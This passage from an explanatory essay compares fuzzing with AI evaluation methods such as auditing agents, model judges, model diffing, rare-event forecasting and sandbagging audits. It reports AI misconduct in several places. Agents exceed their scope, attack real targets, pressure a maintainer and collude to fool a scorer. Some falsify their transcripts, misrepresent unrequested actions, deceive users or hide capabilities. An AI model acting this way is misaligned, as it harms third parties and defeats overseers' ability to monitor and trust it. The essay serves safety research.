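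A program's bugs differ greatly in how often a fuzzer triggers them. Suppose the easiest bug takes a million inputs on average, the next two million, the next four million, and so on. The fuzzer then finds about one more bug each time the number of inputs doubles, so finding ten more takes about a thousand times as many inputs. A known bug is one of the easier ones, and doubling the machines halves the time needed to find it again.

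Böhme and Falk's simulations produced the same pattern when the chances were spread out in this way. The pattern would not hold if all the remaining bugs were about equally hard to find, because a modest increase in computing would then find most of them. Their measurements suggest that real bugs and branches are spread out, but the evidence is weaker for bugs, because they had only the 25 known vulnerabilities and a count of how many runs on OSS-Fuzz programs crashed.

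Progress was also uneven. On three of the six programs fuzzed with AFL, using many times more machines helped even less than the rule predicts. On libxml2, coverage rose unexpectedly late in the run, perhaps because AFL got past an obstacle, as it did in the JPEG library between the tenth and fifteenth minutes.

By the same rule, fuzzing many programs briefly is worthwhile, which fits the finding by Shirai and colleagues that fuzzing an OSS-Fuzz project is far more likely to find a bug in the first session than in a later one.

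### Starting discovery again

The exponential growth in computation applies to running the same fuzzer in the same way. When Böhme and Falk asked practitioners for comments, Cornelius Aschermann, one of the developers of Nautilus, replied that the difficulty of a bug is not fixed and that better mutations and feedback can cut the computation needed by orders of magnitude. In an extreme example, splitting a four-byte magic-value check into single-byte checks gives a speed-up that would otherwise take about four million times as many machines.

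A new harness can help even more, because it lets the fuzzer reach new code. The residual risk estimated with the old harness does not cover that code. Almost everything the program does there will be new at first, so the estimate starts high again. Fuzzing can therefore find several bugs in a project soon after somebody writes another harness, even if it had found none for years.

A new seed usually doesn't change which code the fuzzer can reach, but it changes the odds of reaching it. A behaviour that needed a dozen lucky changes in a row may be one change away from the new seed. This is how the four million small video files exposed bugs in GStreamer.

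A new oracle can find bugs without new inputs, as AddressSanitizer did when Chromium's developers ran their existing tests with it. In Böhme's terms, a harmless run and a run with a silent memory error belonged to the same species under the old oracle, but not under the new one. The earlier clean runs don't count towards the 3/n bound for the new kind of failure, though a tester can quickly replay the saved corpus to check for it.

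A low estimate is therefore a better reason to change the set-up than to stop testing. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, discuss stopping a run when it finds fewer than a set number of new branches, such as ten in 15 minutes. This is a sensible way to decide where to use computer time, but falling below the threshold doesn't show that the program is safe.

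### How far to trust comparisons of fuzzers

A tester who wants a better fuzzer has to rely on published comparisons, which luck can easily distort. A fuzzer that takes 24 hours on average to find a certain bug has about a 63 percent chance of finding it in any single 24-hour run. If two identical copies each run for 24 hours, there is nearly an even chance that exactly one finds the bug. Someone who ran each copy once could then report that one was better.

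In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) assessed the experiments in 32 fuzzing papers and found problems in every one. Their own extensive experiments with an existing fuzzer showed that such problems can lead to wrong or misleading conclusions. Some of the 32 papers may still have reached correct conclusions, but a reader could not safely rely on their experiments to tell which.

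*Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing* (Schloegel et al., 2024) later surveyed 150 papers published between 2018 and 2023 and tried to reproduce the results of eight. Reproduction is the more demanding check, because a survey relies on each paper's description of its experiment.

Böhme and Falk recommend comparing how long two fuzzers take to find the same bugs or reach the same code. Researchers often report instead how much more code one fuzzer reaches in a fixed time, which can make a large advantage look small. If the time needed grows exponentially with each extra branch, and one fuzzer reaches 2 percent more code in a day, the other might need many days to reach as much.

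The seeds a fuzzer starts with can also change the result. Böhme and Falk removed the seeds that OSS-Fuzz projects supply, because with them libFuzzer soon almost stopped finding anything new. Their results therefore describe fuzzing from scratch. A fuzzer that does well from scratch may have little advantage on a project with a good seed corpus, which most OSS-Fuzz users have.

Claims that one fuzzer beats another by some percentage therefore deserve caution, especially if they come from the fuzzer's developers and rest on a few runs. The tests of Nautilus, with 20 runs of each configuration, are more convincing than Zalewski's single comparison on GNU patch or the one-off runs of LangFuzz. Reports of individual bugs are more reliable than any of these rankings, because a fuzzer saves the input that caused the failure and anyone can rerun it.

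## Which parts of fuzzing have been carried over to AI models, and what have they found?

Researchers have tried four parts of fuzzing on AI models: coverage feedback, automatic input generation, oracles and differential testing. Coverage feedback has mostly been disappointing. Automatic input generation is good at finding new examples of known behaviour. The usual oracle is a second AI model, and researchers seldom measure how well it agrees with people. Differential testing, which compares two models, has revealed differences that nobody had listed, though most are minor.

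### Neuron coverage

A coverage-guided fuzzer has few new branches to find in a neural network, because the network performs much the same calculations on every input. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found in *DeepXplore* that one random input ran all of the code in most of the networks they tested.

They proposed measuring neuron coverage instead. A neuron combines the numbers it receives into one output, called its activation. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. The single random input that ran all the code covered less than 10 percent of the neurons.

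Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the same input covers 67 percent of a six-neuron network at a threshold of 0 and 17 percent at 0.75.

DeepXplore needs at least two networks trained for the same task, such as recognising cars. It works as follows:

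1. Start from an ordinary image that all the networks classify the same way.
2. Calculate how small changes to the image would affect each network.
3. Change the image in the direction that makes one network disagree with the others and activates neurons that earlier tests missed.
4. Repeat until the networks disagree, then save the image.

Unlike AFL, DeepXplore can predict what a change to an input will do, because a network's output varies smoothly with its input. Disagreement between networks serves as the test oracle, so nobody has to label the images.

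Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks and found thousands of wrong answers, at about one a second on a laptop. One self-driving network correctly turned left at a bend but turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version of the same picture. Researchers already knew that such networks sometimes misread images, so these were new examples of a known kind of failure.

*TensorFuzz* (2018) is closer to AFL. It keeps an input if the network's activations differ enough from those that earlier inputs produced. Activations can take almost any value, so nearly every input would count as new without some minimum distance. According to *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018), TensorFuzz found numerical errors, inputs on which a network and its compressed copy gave different outputs, and bad output from a model that generates text one character at a time.

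Neither result shows that the coverage measure itself helped. Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether it does, using two standard methods for making small changes to an image that fool a network. They added a term to these methods that rewards activating more neurons, then generated 2,095 sets of test images for eight networks. The table shows how neuron coverage related to three qualities of a good test set, with 64 results for each.

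| Quality of the test set | Strong positive link | Negative link |
|---|---|---|
| How often the images fooled the network | 2 | 33 |
| How natural the images looked | 1 | 44 |
| How evenly the network's answers were spread | 3 | 21 |

Raising neuron coverage therefore usually didn't help, and the test sets with higher coverage were often worse. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making coverage the goal of test generation, though they don't call it useless. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a similar result from another group, in which a fuzzer guided by coverage did worse than a method that looked for changes that fool the network.

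A likely reason is that a newly active neuron is a much weaker sign of progress than newly reached code. When AFL gets past a check in a JPEG reader, it can reach code that was unreachable before, whereas every neuron in a network can already influence the answer to some degree.

The results for language models are similar. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven coverage measures on five models from families such as BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA. Inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32 percent more than inputs with random noise, so the measures were mostly detecting that an input was unfamiliar. Using coverage to guide generation produced slightly more inputs that caused errors (4.56 percent more according to the abstract, 3.35 percent according to the introduction). The measures did usually detect how varied a test set was. The models are all small or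 old by current standards.

### Coverage of concepts

Newer measures count concepts instead of neurons. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. People can often recognise what a feature stands for, such as a topic or a tone.

*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) uses these features to find concepts that a collection of benchmarks never or barely exercises. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) uses them to find benchmarks whose questions keep activating the same features or that overlap with another benchmark. *RACC* (2026) measures how well a set of safety tests covers the directions in a model's internal state that correspond to safety concepts. The paper notes that very few researchers have studied coverage for large language models, and that the older neuron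 measures take too much computation at that size.

*Less is Enough* (2026) comes closest to a fuzzer's loop. It lists the features that a dataset fails to activate, then generates new text to activate them. However, its purpose is to make datasets more varied, and it has no oracle to detect failures.

These measures can show a tester which subjects the tests have neglected. But activating a chemistry feature, for example, shows only that chemistry came up, not whether the model did anything dangerous with it. The list of features also depends on the text used to train the autoencoder, so a concept missing from that text may not appear as a gap.

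### Searching for a described behaviour

Other tools use models to write the test inputs. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025), researchers at Transluce, a non-profit lab, trained one language model to find prompts that make another behave in a described way. The training has three parts:

1. The investigator learns to work backwards, from a reply to a prompt that could have produced it.
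2. Reinforcement learning rewards it for prompts that make the target model more likely to show the wanted behaviour.
3. Further rounds of training encourage more varied prompts.

A tester supplies a written description of the behaviour, such as a particular false statement. The investigator writes 25 prompts for each description, and a judge model decides whether the replies match it. In a test based on symptoms of psychological disorders, an investigator that had completed only the first part of the training scored 0.755 on this measure. But one sample prompt, for a description of someone who picks at their skin, was instead about a person who can't part with possessions.

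Transluce later used such agents to estimate how common rare behaviours are in models including Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. According to its description on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, the agents write realistic prompts, and the method gives a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model shows a behaviour. This complements the 3/n rule, which gives an upper bound.

An investigator can find a prompt that nobody would have thought of, but it searches only for the behaviour described to it, so it finds new instances of a known kind of behaviour.

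### Automated auditors

An automated auditor covers more ground, because it starts from a scenario and can react to whatever the model does. The best-documented one is Anthropic's *Petri* (2025). A researcher writes a few sentences, called a seed instruction, that describe a situation and what to test. Petri then does the rest:

1. An auditor model plays the user and invents the tools, files and messages that the target model sees.
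2. It continues the conversation over many turns, and can go back to an earlier point and try another approach.
3. A judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on 36 qualities, such as deceiving the user or trying to avoid being shut down.
4. People read the transcripts with the most interesting scores and revise the seed instructions.

The fourth step serves as coverage feedback. Going back to an earlier point resembles AFL building on a saved input, but Petri has no corpus that automatically carries discoveries from one audit into the next.

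Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 seed instructions. Five models took turns as auditor and as judge, which gave 555 transcripts and 2,775 sets of scores for each model tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did best overall, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at worrying rates.

The audits also produced many cases of whistleblowing, in which a model discovered apparent wrongdoing in a fictional company and reported it without being asked. Anthropic already knew about this behaviour. After reading transcripts, its researchers suspected that the models were partly following story conventions, so they wrote scenarios in which nothing was wrong. Models still sometimes reported a company for dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. This added a new and useful detail about a known behaviour, but people had thought of the explanation and designed the test.

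The auditor caused some of the failures. Gemini 2.5 Pro, as auditor, confused its role with the target's in about 10 percent of transcripts. Other auditors asked leading questions such as "Are there any authorities that should know?", so the test measured whether the target followed hints instead of whether it acted independently. Their messages also didn't read like a person's, with the word "curious" appearing 233 times as often as in real chats.

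Such details matter because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. The xz backdoor similarly checked for debugging settings to avoid investigators, although a model can do this without anybody having designed it to. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tries to make the scenarios more believable. Another model now checks each of the auditor's messages and has implausible ones rewritten, and Anthropic revised the seed instructions by hand. Together, the two changes produced a median drop of 47.3 percent in how often Claude models said they were being tested. Anthropic has no firm figure for how often models recognise a test without saying so.

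After Anthropic hid the opportunities for misbehaviour among ordinary material, some models missed them. Several models then scored lower for taking drastic action unprompted, but part of that improvement may only mean that they missed the opportunities. A fuzzer has the same problem if its harness stops before it reaches the code under test.

The new version also raised the number of seed instructions to 181. In the transcripts, researchers noticed that Grok 4 would take an action nobody had asked for and then misrepresent it when questioned. The scoring list already included both behaviors, but the researchers seem to have found the combination by reading the transcripts.

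Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds evaluation tools. Petri's third version can test a model with the instructions and surrounding software it would have in actual use. The UK's AI Security Institute now uses Petri as a major part of its testing for whether models tend to sabotage AI research.

A forerunner of Petri produced the best candidate for a new kind of behaviour. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes this forerunner, an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. In a test with known answers, it found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had planted in models. It also brought out what Anthropic calls a "spiritual bliss" state in Claude Opus 4. Two copies of the model very often began to express spiritual bliss if they talked to each other for long enough. A tester probably wouldn't have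 thought to look for that. However, the post doesn't establish that the agent noticed it before any person did, and the behaviour is strange rather than dangerous.

Anthropic says that current models are poor at inventing realistic scenarios but good at varying ones that a person supplies. The range of scenarios Petri covers therefore depends largely on the people who write its seeds. *AuditBench* (2026), which tests auditing agents on models with hidden behaviours, found that the agents' success varied greatly with how the behaviour was trained into the model. The agents did best with tools that only converse with the model, such as one that starts the model's reply for it, and worse with tools that examine its internals.

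### A model as the judge

No sanitizer can detect deception or a threat, so auditing tools usually rely on a second model to read the transcript.

Anthropic checked how consistent Petri's judges were. When the same judge scored a transcript twice, the correlation between its scores was typically between 0.75 and 0.85, where 1 would mean that the two sets of scores ranked the transcripts identically. Different judges also had different habits:

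- o4-mini tended to give either a 1 or a 10, and underrated worrying transcripts.
- GPT-5 rated OpenAI's models as less misaligned than the other judges did, but largely agreed with them about other companies' models.
- Some judges marked a transcript as misaligned even when their instructions ruled that out. Extra categories such as "disappointing behaviour" seemed to reduce this, perhaps because the judge could record its concern there.

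Anthropic does not report how often the judges agreed with people. It advises users to read a sample of transcripts, and warns that the judge may miss subtle misbehaviour and flag harmless acts. Consistent scores are a poor substitute for this check, because a judge can make the same mistake every time.

Some researchers have compared model judges with people, but on a small scale. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) used a model to rate how similar two replies were, and 25 of its ratings were checked by hand. Even if all 25 had been right, the 3/n rule would put the upper bound on the error rate at about 12 percent.

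*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) shows how a tester can rely less on a judge. The tested model works in a simulated office where fixed rules decide whether an action takes effect. To act, it must supply identifiers that appear only in the messages, so it can't take the harmful action by accident without having read the facts. These rules are closer to a sanitizer than to a judge, but they can't easily decide what a message means. In three of the five disputed verdicts, the judge had counted a polite request from the model as a threat.

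The judge's list of behaviours also limits what the tool can find. If none of Petri's 36 qualities describes a behaviour, the judge can record it only under a general heading such as "needs attention". Those headings are the nearest equivalent of the crash in Miller's experiments, which revealed a strange new bug in csh without identifying it. Unlike a crash, though, a high score under a general heading depends on what the judge model is already inclined to rate as worrying, so an unfamiliar behaviour that looks ordinary may get a low score and never reach a human reader.

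### Comparing two models

Differential testing doesn't need a list of bad behaviours, because any difference between two systems' outputs can point to a problem. It works less well for AI models than for compilers, because two models often give different but equally acceptable answers.

One use is to look for gaps in the rules that developers write for their models. Participants in a fellowship run by Anthropic, working with Thinking Machines Lab, generated more than 300,000 scenarios in which two principles conflict. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded very differently to many of them. These disagreements can point to places where the rules are ambiguous or contradictory, even if no model did anything harmful.

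Another use is to compare a new version of a model with the old one. In April 2025, despite testing, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that comparing the two versions might have revealed the change before release, though nobody has shown this.

Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an agent that makes such comparisons by talking to both models. It sends the same prompts to each, collects up to five replies per prompt, and has at most ten rounds to find a consistent difference. Its instructions tell it to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise. The researchers ran it from 50 starting prompts for each pair of Gemini models, then had another model pick the most interesting findings. These included:

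| Models | Difference |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro | When refusing requests about weapons or violence, 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines, while 3 Pro did so only if the request mentioned self-harm |
| Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.0 refused all unsafe requests in a standard phrase, while 2.5 sometimes complied |
| Gemini 2.5 and 3 Flash | 2.5 misread line breaks in some Python code and missed an error that 3 detected |
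| Gemini 2.5 and 3 Flash | In stories about a "brave" worker, 3 wrote only male heroes and often named them Elias Thorne |

The researchers confirmed these differences only with spot checks, but few testers would have written a test for the name Elias Thorne or for that misreading of line breaks. These are the clearest cases of a tool finding changes that nobody had listed. The most important change for safety, the greater willingness to answer unsafe requests, is also the one ordinary tests would most likely catch.

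Google DeepMind then tried the agent on pairs of models whose differences were already known. When both models were the same, it seldom reported a difference. When one had a hidden instruction to answer prompts of under 30 words in French, the agent reported that the model answered in French when prompts were under about 175 characters, which is nearly right. The agent was generally better at identifying a behaviour than at identifying what triggered it. An agent that could talk to only one model did worse on subtle changes, such as indenting code by two spaces instead of four.

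The agent failed to detect that researchers had trained a version of Gemma to assume its user is a woman. It reported several other differences, such as shorter answers and fewer reminders that the model is an AI, and the ones the researchers checked appeared to be true. Google DeepMind attributes the failure to the test model, because the training had changed it in more obvious ways. That explanation is reasonable, but any real update also changes many things at once, and an obvious harmless change can take up the search before it reaches a subtle one. The easily triggered hang in PDFBox had the same effect on fuzzers in DARPA's contest.

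### Comparing the models' internals

The tool in Jiralerspong and Bricken's paper compares two models' activations instead of their replies. It translates the activations into one list of features, with one section for features both models share and a separate section for features reserved for each model. Earlier versions tended to force everything into the shared section. In a test on artificial data with 102 known differences, the new design found more of them but also raised more false alarms.

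Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) reports that one comparison can produce thousands of candidate features, only a small fraction of which may matter. To test a candidate, the researchers turn the feature up or down and see whether the model's replies change. They found three notable ones in small open models:

- A feature in Qwen3-8B, and a similar one in a DeepSeek model, controlled censorship in line with the Chinese Communist Party. With it turned down, Qwen would discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre.
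- A feature in Llama-3.1-8B produced claims of American superiority when turned up. Turning it down had no noticeable effect, so its influence on ordinary replies is unclear.
- A feature in GPT-OSS-20B controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted text.

The tool found the Chinese feature in all five runs and the American one in four. Anthropic calls the Chinese feature an "unknown unknown", but an earlier report that a DeepSeek model refused to discuss such topics had prompted the comparison. The result is therefore better evidence that the tool can rediscover a known kind of behaviour without a description of it than that it can find an unknown one. Anthropic had not yet applied the tool to frontier models when it published these results.

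It isn't clear that examining a model's internals is worth the extra effort. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared two ways of analysing models' replies, one using a plain language model and the other a sparse autoencoder. The two methods performed about equally well overall, with different strengths.

Rare changes are difficult for all these methods, because a behaviour that appears once in thousands of replies will probably be absent from a small sample. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, proposes exaggerating the effect of training until rare behaviour becomes common. A language model gives every possible next word a score and turns the scores into probabilities. Goodfire's method extends the change in each score:

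```
exaggerated score = score after + α × (score after − score before)
```

Suppose that a model is choosing between a harmless word and a harmful one, and that training raised the harmful word's score from 0 to 1 while the harmless word's stayed at 5. With α set to 4, the harmful word's score becomes 1 + 4 × (1 − 0) = 5:

| Model | Harmless word | Harmful word | Chance of the harmful word |
|---|---|---|---|
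| Before training | 5 | 0 | 0.7% |
| After training | 5 | 1 | 1.8% |
| Exaggerated | 5 | 5 | 50% |

A tester would see the harmful word in about half of the exaggerated model's replies. But people will use the ordinary version, so the tester still has to look for the behaviour there. In this example, it would appear in about one in 55 of that version's replies.

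## What does fuzzing's record imply for finding AI capabilities nobody anticipated?

Fuzzing's record is good evidence that testing AI systems on inputs no expert chose will find surprises. It is weaker evidence that such testing will reveal a capability nobody has imagined, because fuzzers varied the input freely but checked for kinds of failure that people had already defined.

### Open-ended search

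Experts repeatedly missed bugs that a machine then found by trying strange inputs, and this is the best reason to run similar searches on AI models. The fuzzer AFL found two new flaws in bash while specialists were studying the same code. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that people often discover an AI system's unexpected capabilities only after its developer has released it. It calls for efficient ways to infer rare or suppressed capabilities that testers can't easily bring out in a laboratory.

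Some security specialists want AI testers to borrow directly from software testing. *AI Red Teaming*, a post by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, treats red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) as part of software testing. The agency advises AI evaluators not to reinvent that field, which has more than 40 years of experience.

But fuzzing worked under conditions that may not hold for unknown capabilities. *ParaFuzz* (2023), which adapts fuzzing to search for useful prompts, lists two: a clear, measurable goal, such as running more code, and uncertainty about what the input should look like. A search for unknown capabilities has that uncertainty but no such goal. A crash is always a fault, but an AI model that has learned to do something dangerous is working well, and its output may look like any other competent answer.

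The csh crash in Miller's 1990 study is the best answer to this objection, because it led people to an unfamiliar kind of mistake. If AI testers had a sign of trouble as general as a crash, they could find a new kind of danger without describing it first.

Current tools are also less open-ended than they look. *AuditBench* gave an investigating agent the results of audits by Petri, Anthropic's automated auditor, and asked it to identify hidden behaviours in test models. The agent succeeded in 30.9 percent of runs, compared with 35.5 percent when it could only chat with the models. The effect varied by behaviour. With Petri's results, the agent identified a habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. It identified a behaviour involving animal welfare in 37 runs with the results and 60 without. The paper attributes the shortfall to Petri's standard seed instructions,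 which mostly describe high-stakes chances for sabotage.

Others object mainly to the claims people make for the search. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed red-teaming exercises and research and concluded that presenting the practice as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". Microsoft's team reached a similar conclusion from experience in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). Automation helped them cover more risks, but they still consider human judgement crucial and expect the work never to be complete.

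### Detection and the 2026 incidents

Some people infer from cases like AddressSanitizer's success in Chromium that better detection is worth more than extra inputs. Kaur (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by calculation in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If the number of tests is capped, only a more sensitive check can make a very rare harm detectable. Two incidents in July 2026 offer a test of this idea, because AI agents exceeded their allowed scope while testers were measuring something else.

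The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a test of how well seven models could attack a simulated network. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, spread over nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

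In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real harm.

On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Nobody had built a monitor for the evaluation itself. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour, then found the other actions through automated scans and manual reading of the transcripts.

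This supports the argument for better detection. The agents had already shown the behaviour, and more runs without an alarm would only have produced more actions that nobody noticed. Much like the crash in csh, the alarm flagged an ordinary anomaly, and people then found an unfamiliar cause. But if the agent had not used Tor, AISI might have noticed much later.

The other incident was larger. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing whether the agents could exploit known software flaws, and had mistakenly included some impossible tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another used an unsanctioned message board.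 They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

METR did not examine how OpenAI discovered the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report and coverage in Fortune, Hugging Face, the target, disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI did not find until 20 July that the agents it was testing had probably carried it out. The attack had ended a week earlier.

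The incident also exposed a weakness in relying on transcripts. The agents looked for ways to falsify their own records, and METR found small successful falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. A judge model that reads only the transcript would therefore rely on evidence the agent could alter. AISI's alarm, by contrast, came from network traffic. Detection remains laborious even after an alarm. METR had over a thousand very long transcripts to analyse and had to leave much of the work to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

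The test environment mattered as much as the harness does in fuzzing, and better detection alone would not have been enough. If AISI had cut off internet access, its agents could not have contacted real people, and there would have been nothing to detect. AISI also warns that in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task legitimately, and it cannot say how likely the behaviour is elsewhere or to what extent the agents thought the scenario was fictional.

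Both groups of testers expected the models to be able to hack, since they were measuring that ability. AISI was surprised by how its agents used the skill, so its report is better evidence about unexpected behaviour than about unexpected ability. The Hugging Face case comes closer to a new capability. METR found that the agents achieved things together that they could not have achieved alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. A test that scores each agent separately would not measure what the agents can do together.

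### Putting a number on a clean search

A fuzzing team that finds no bugs can still estimate the residual risk. Researchers have proposed several ways to get a similar estimate for AI systems. A successful attack is a poor basis for one because, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out, finding one input that causes a failure does not show how often the failure occurs.

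Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a safety test may contain a thousand prompts, while users send models billions a day. A test that small can easily miss a behaviour that only one prompt in a million brings out.

Their method makes use of the fact that a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A model may refuse a prompt almost always but give a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. Jones and colleagues call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. It lets a tester distinguish a prompt that nearly worked from one that never would, even if both got refusals in the test. They then make a forecast in four steps:

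1. Estimate the elicitation probability of every prompt in the test.
2. Select the ten highest.
3. Fit a curve to how the highest values rise as the number of prompts grows.
4. Extend the curve to the number of prompts expected in real use.

The curve assumes that each tenfold increase in prompts shrinks the exponent of the highest probability by the same factor. Suppose that the worst prompt in a hundred has a probability of 10^−6 and the worst in a thousand has 10^−4. The exponent has fallen to two-thirds of its earlier size, so the forecast keeps multiplying it by two-thirds:

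| Prompts | Exponent | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −2.67 | About 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.78 | About 1 in 60 |

If the tester tried each of the first thousand prompts once, the model would probably refuse them all. But among 100,000 prompts, the tester should expect one prompt to get a harmful answer about once in 60 tries.

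Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for four models made by Anthropic. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72 percent were that close, and 34 percent were too low, which is the more dangerous error. The typical error across all settings was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large.

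These figures mostly measure the chance that the model would produce one particular sentence, which is quicker to calculate than the chance of any useful answer. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole replies and searched them for a keyword. In 75 percent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether some prompt would work more than half the time.

Jones and colleagues did not test how the method performs when real users send different kinds of prompts from those in the test, as people trying to get around a model's refusals would. The tester also has to name a behaviour before estimating how common it is. The method can therefore show that a known danger is more common than a small test suggests, but it can't find an unknown one.

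Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, estimate the chance that the next session will contain a kind of failure not yet seen, which is closer to what a tester wants to know. This is the Good-Turing problem that Böhme brought to fuzzing. The usual bounds hold only if the tester fixes the number of runs beforehand, because a tester who checks after every run and stops as soon as the figure looks low may be stopping on a lucky fluctuation. Li and colleagues derive a bound that remains valid however often the tester checks it.

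The researchers tested the method on 5,001 real sessions of people working with coding agents. A judge model found failures in at most 1,033 sessions, and these fell into 538 categories, so most kinds of failure were rare. When the researchers drew sessions at random, they needed about 3,045 on average to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10 percent. A version that used a cheap judge for most sessions reduced the number of careful checks to 896 but required examining 8,943 sessions.

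A 10 percent chance of catastrophic failure is far too high, and establishing a much lower limit would take many more sessions. The tester also needs a judge that can recognise new kinds of failure, and a capability that looks like good work would not be counted as one.

According to Li and colleagues, AI testing differs from fuzzing because software testers usually try to cover a program's inputs and outputs evenly, whereas AI developers want to cover the ways people will use the system. Their bound therefore describes ordinary use and doesn't apply to an attacker who searches for the worst prompt. Testing a model against such an attacker is much like testing a program that strangers can send data to.

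Kaur, who works in the research lab of the company APIsec, calculated how much a clean test can establish. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model gives harmful answers at a certain rate or at half that rate, and 520 prompts produce none. The result favours the lower rate, but the strength of the evidence depends on how rare the harm is:

| Higher of the two rates | Shift in the odds towards the lower rate |
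|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 14-fold |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3-fold |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.03-fold |

Even 100,000 clean prompts could not change the odds by a factor of two if the higher rate was below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger is this rare, because nobody has good figures. But Kaur argues that for dangers this rare, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. A more sensitive judge can help by counting milder signs of the same harm, but the result then applies only to those milder signs.

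All these calculations assume that test runs do not affect one another, which was false in the 2026 incidents. At OpenAI, hundreds of agents worked together. At AISI, one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. In both cases, a tester who treated the runs as separate trials would have miscalculated the risk.

### Models that hide what they can do

The xz backdoor evaded fuzzing because its author designed it to. Many people therefore expect automated search to fail when an AI model hides a capability, a behavior researchers call sandbagging. Such a failure would undermine a common argument for releasing a model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that safety arguments often assume a model probably can't cause harm with a capability it has not shown in tests.

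*The limits of black box evaluations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a hypothetical model that can tell whether an input belongs to the test. The model sends test inputs to a harmless component and handles everything else with its full abilities, so passing any number of tests is no evidence about the rest of the model. Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* similarly argues that searching hard for bad behaviour is useful, but that finding none is unlikely to be strong evidence that a model isn't deliberately working against its developers' safety measures.

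Some evidence suggests that real models can behave this way. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which leading models behaved differently under evaluation and could imitate weaker systems. *Evasive Intelligence* (Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues, 2026) compares the problem with malware that behaves harmlessly when it detects that it is being analysed, and describes the evidence for AI as preliminary and limited to controlled conditions.

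Blind audits test whether investigators can detect concealment. Taylor and colleagues based theirs on an audit by Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025), but added harmless models designed to look suspicious. A red team prepared five models from Llama 3.3 70B. It trained two to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally but had odd habits, such as using too many double negatives. A separate blue team had to work out which models were hiding something.

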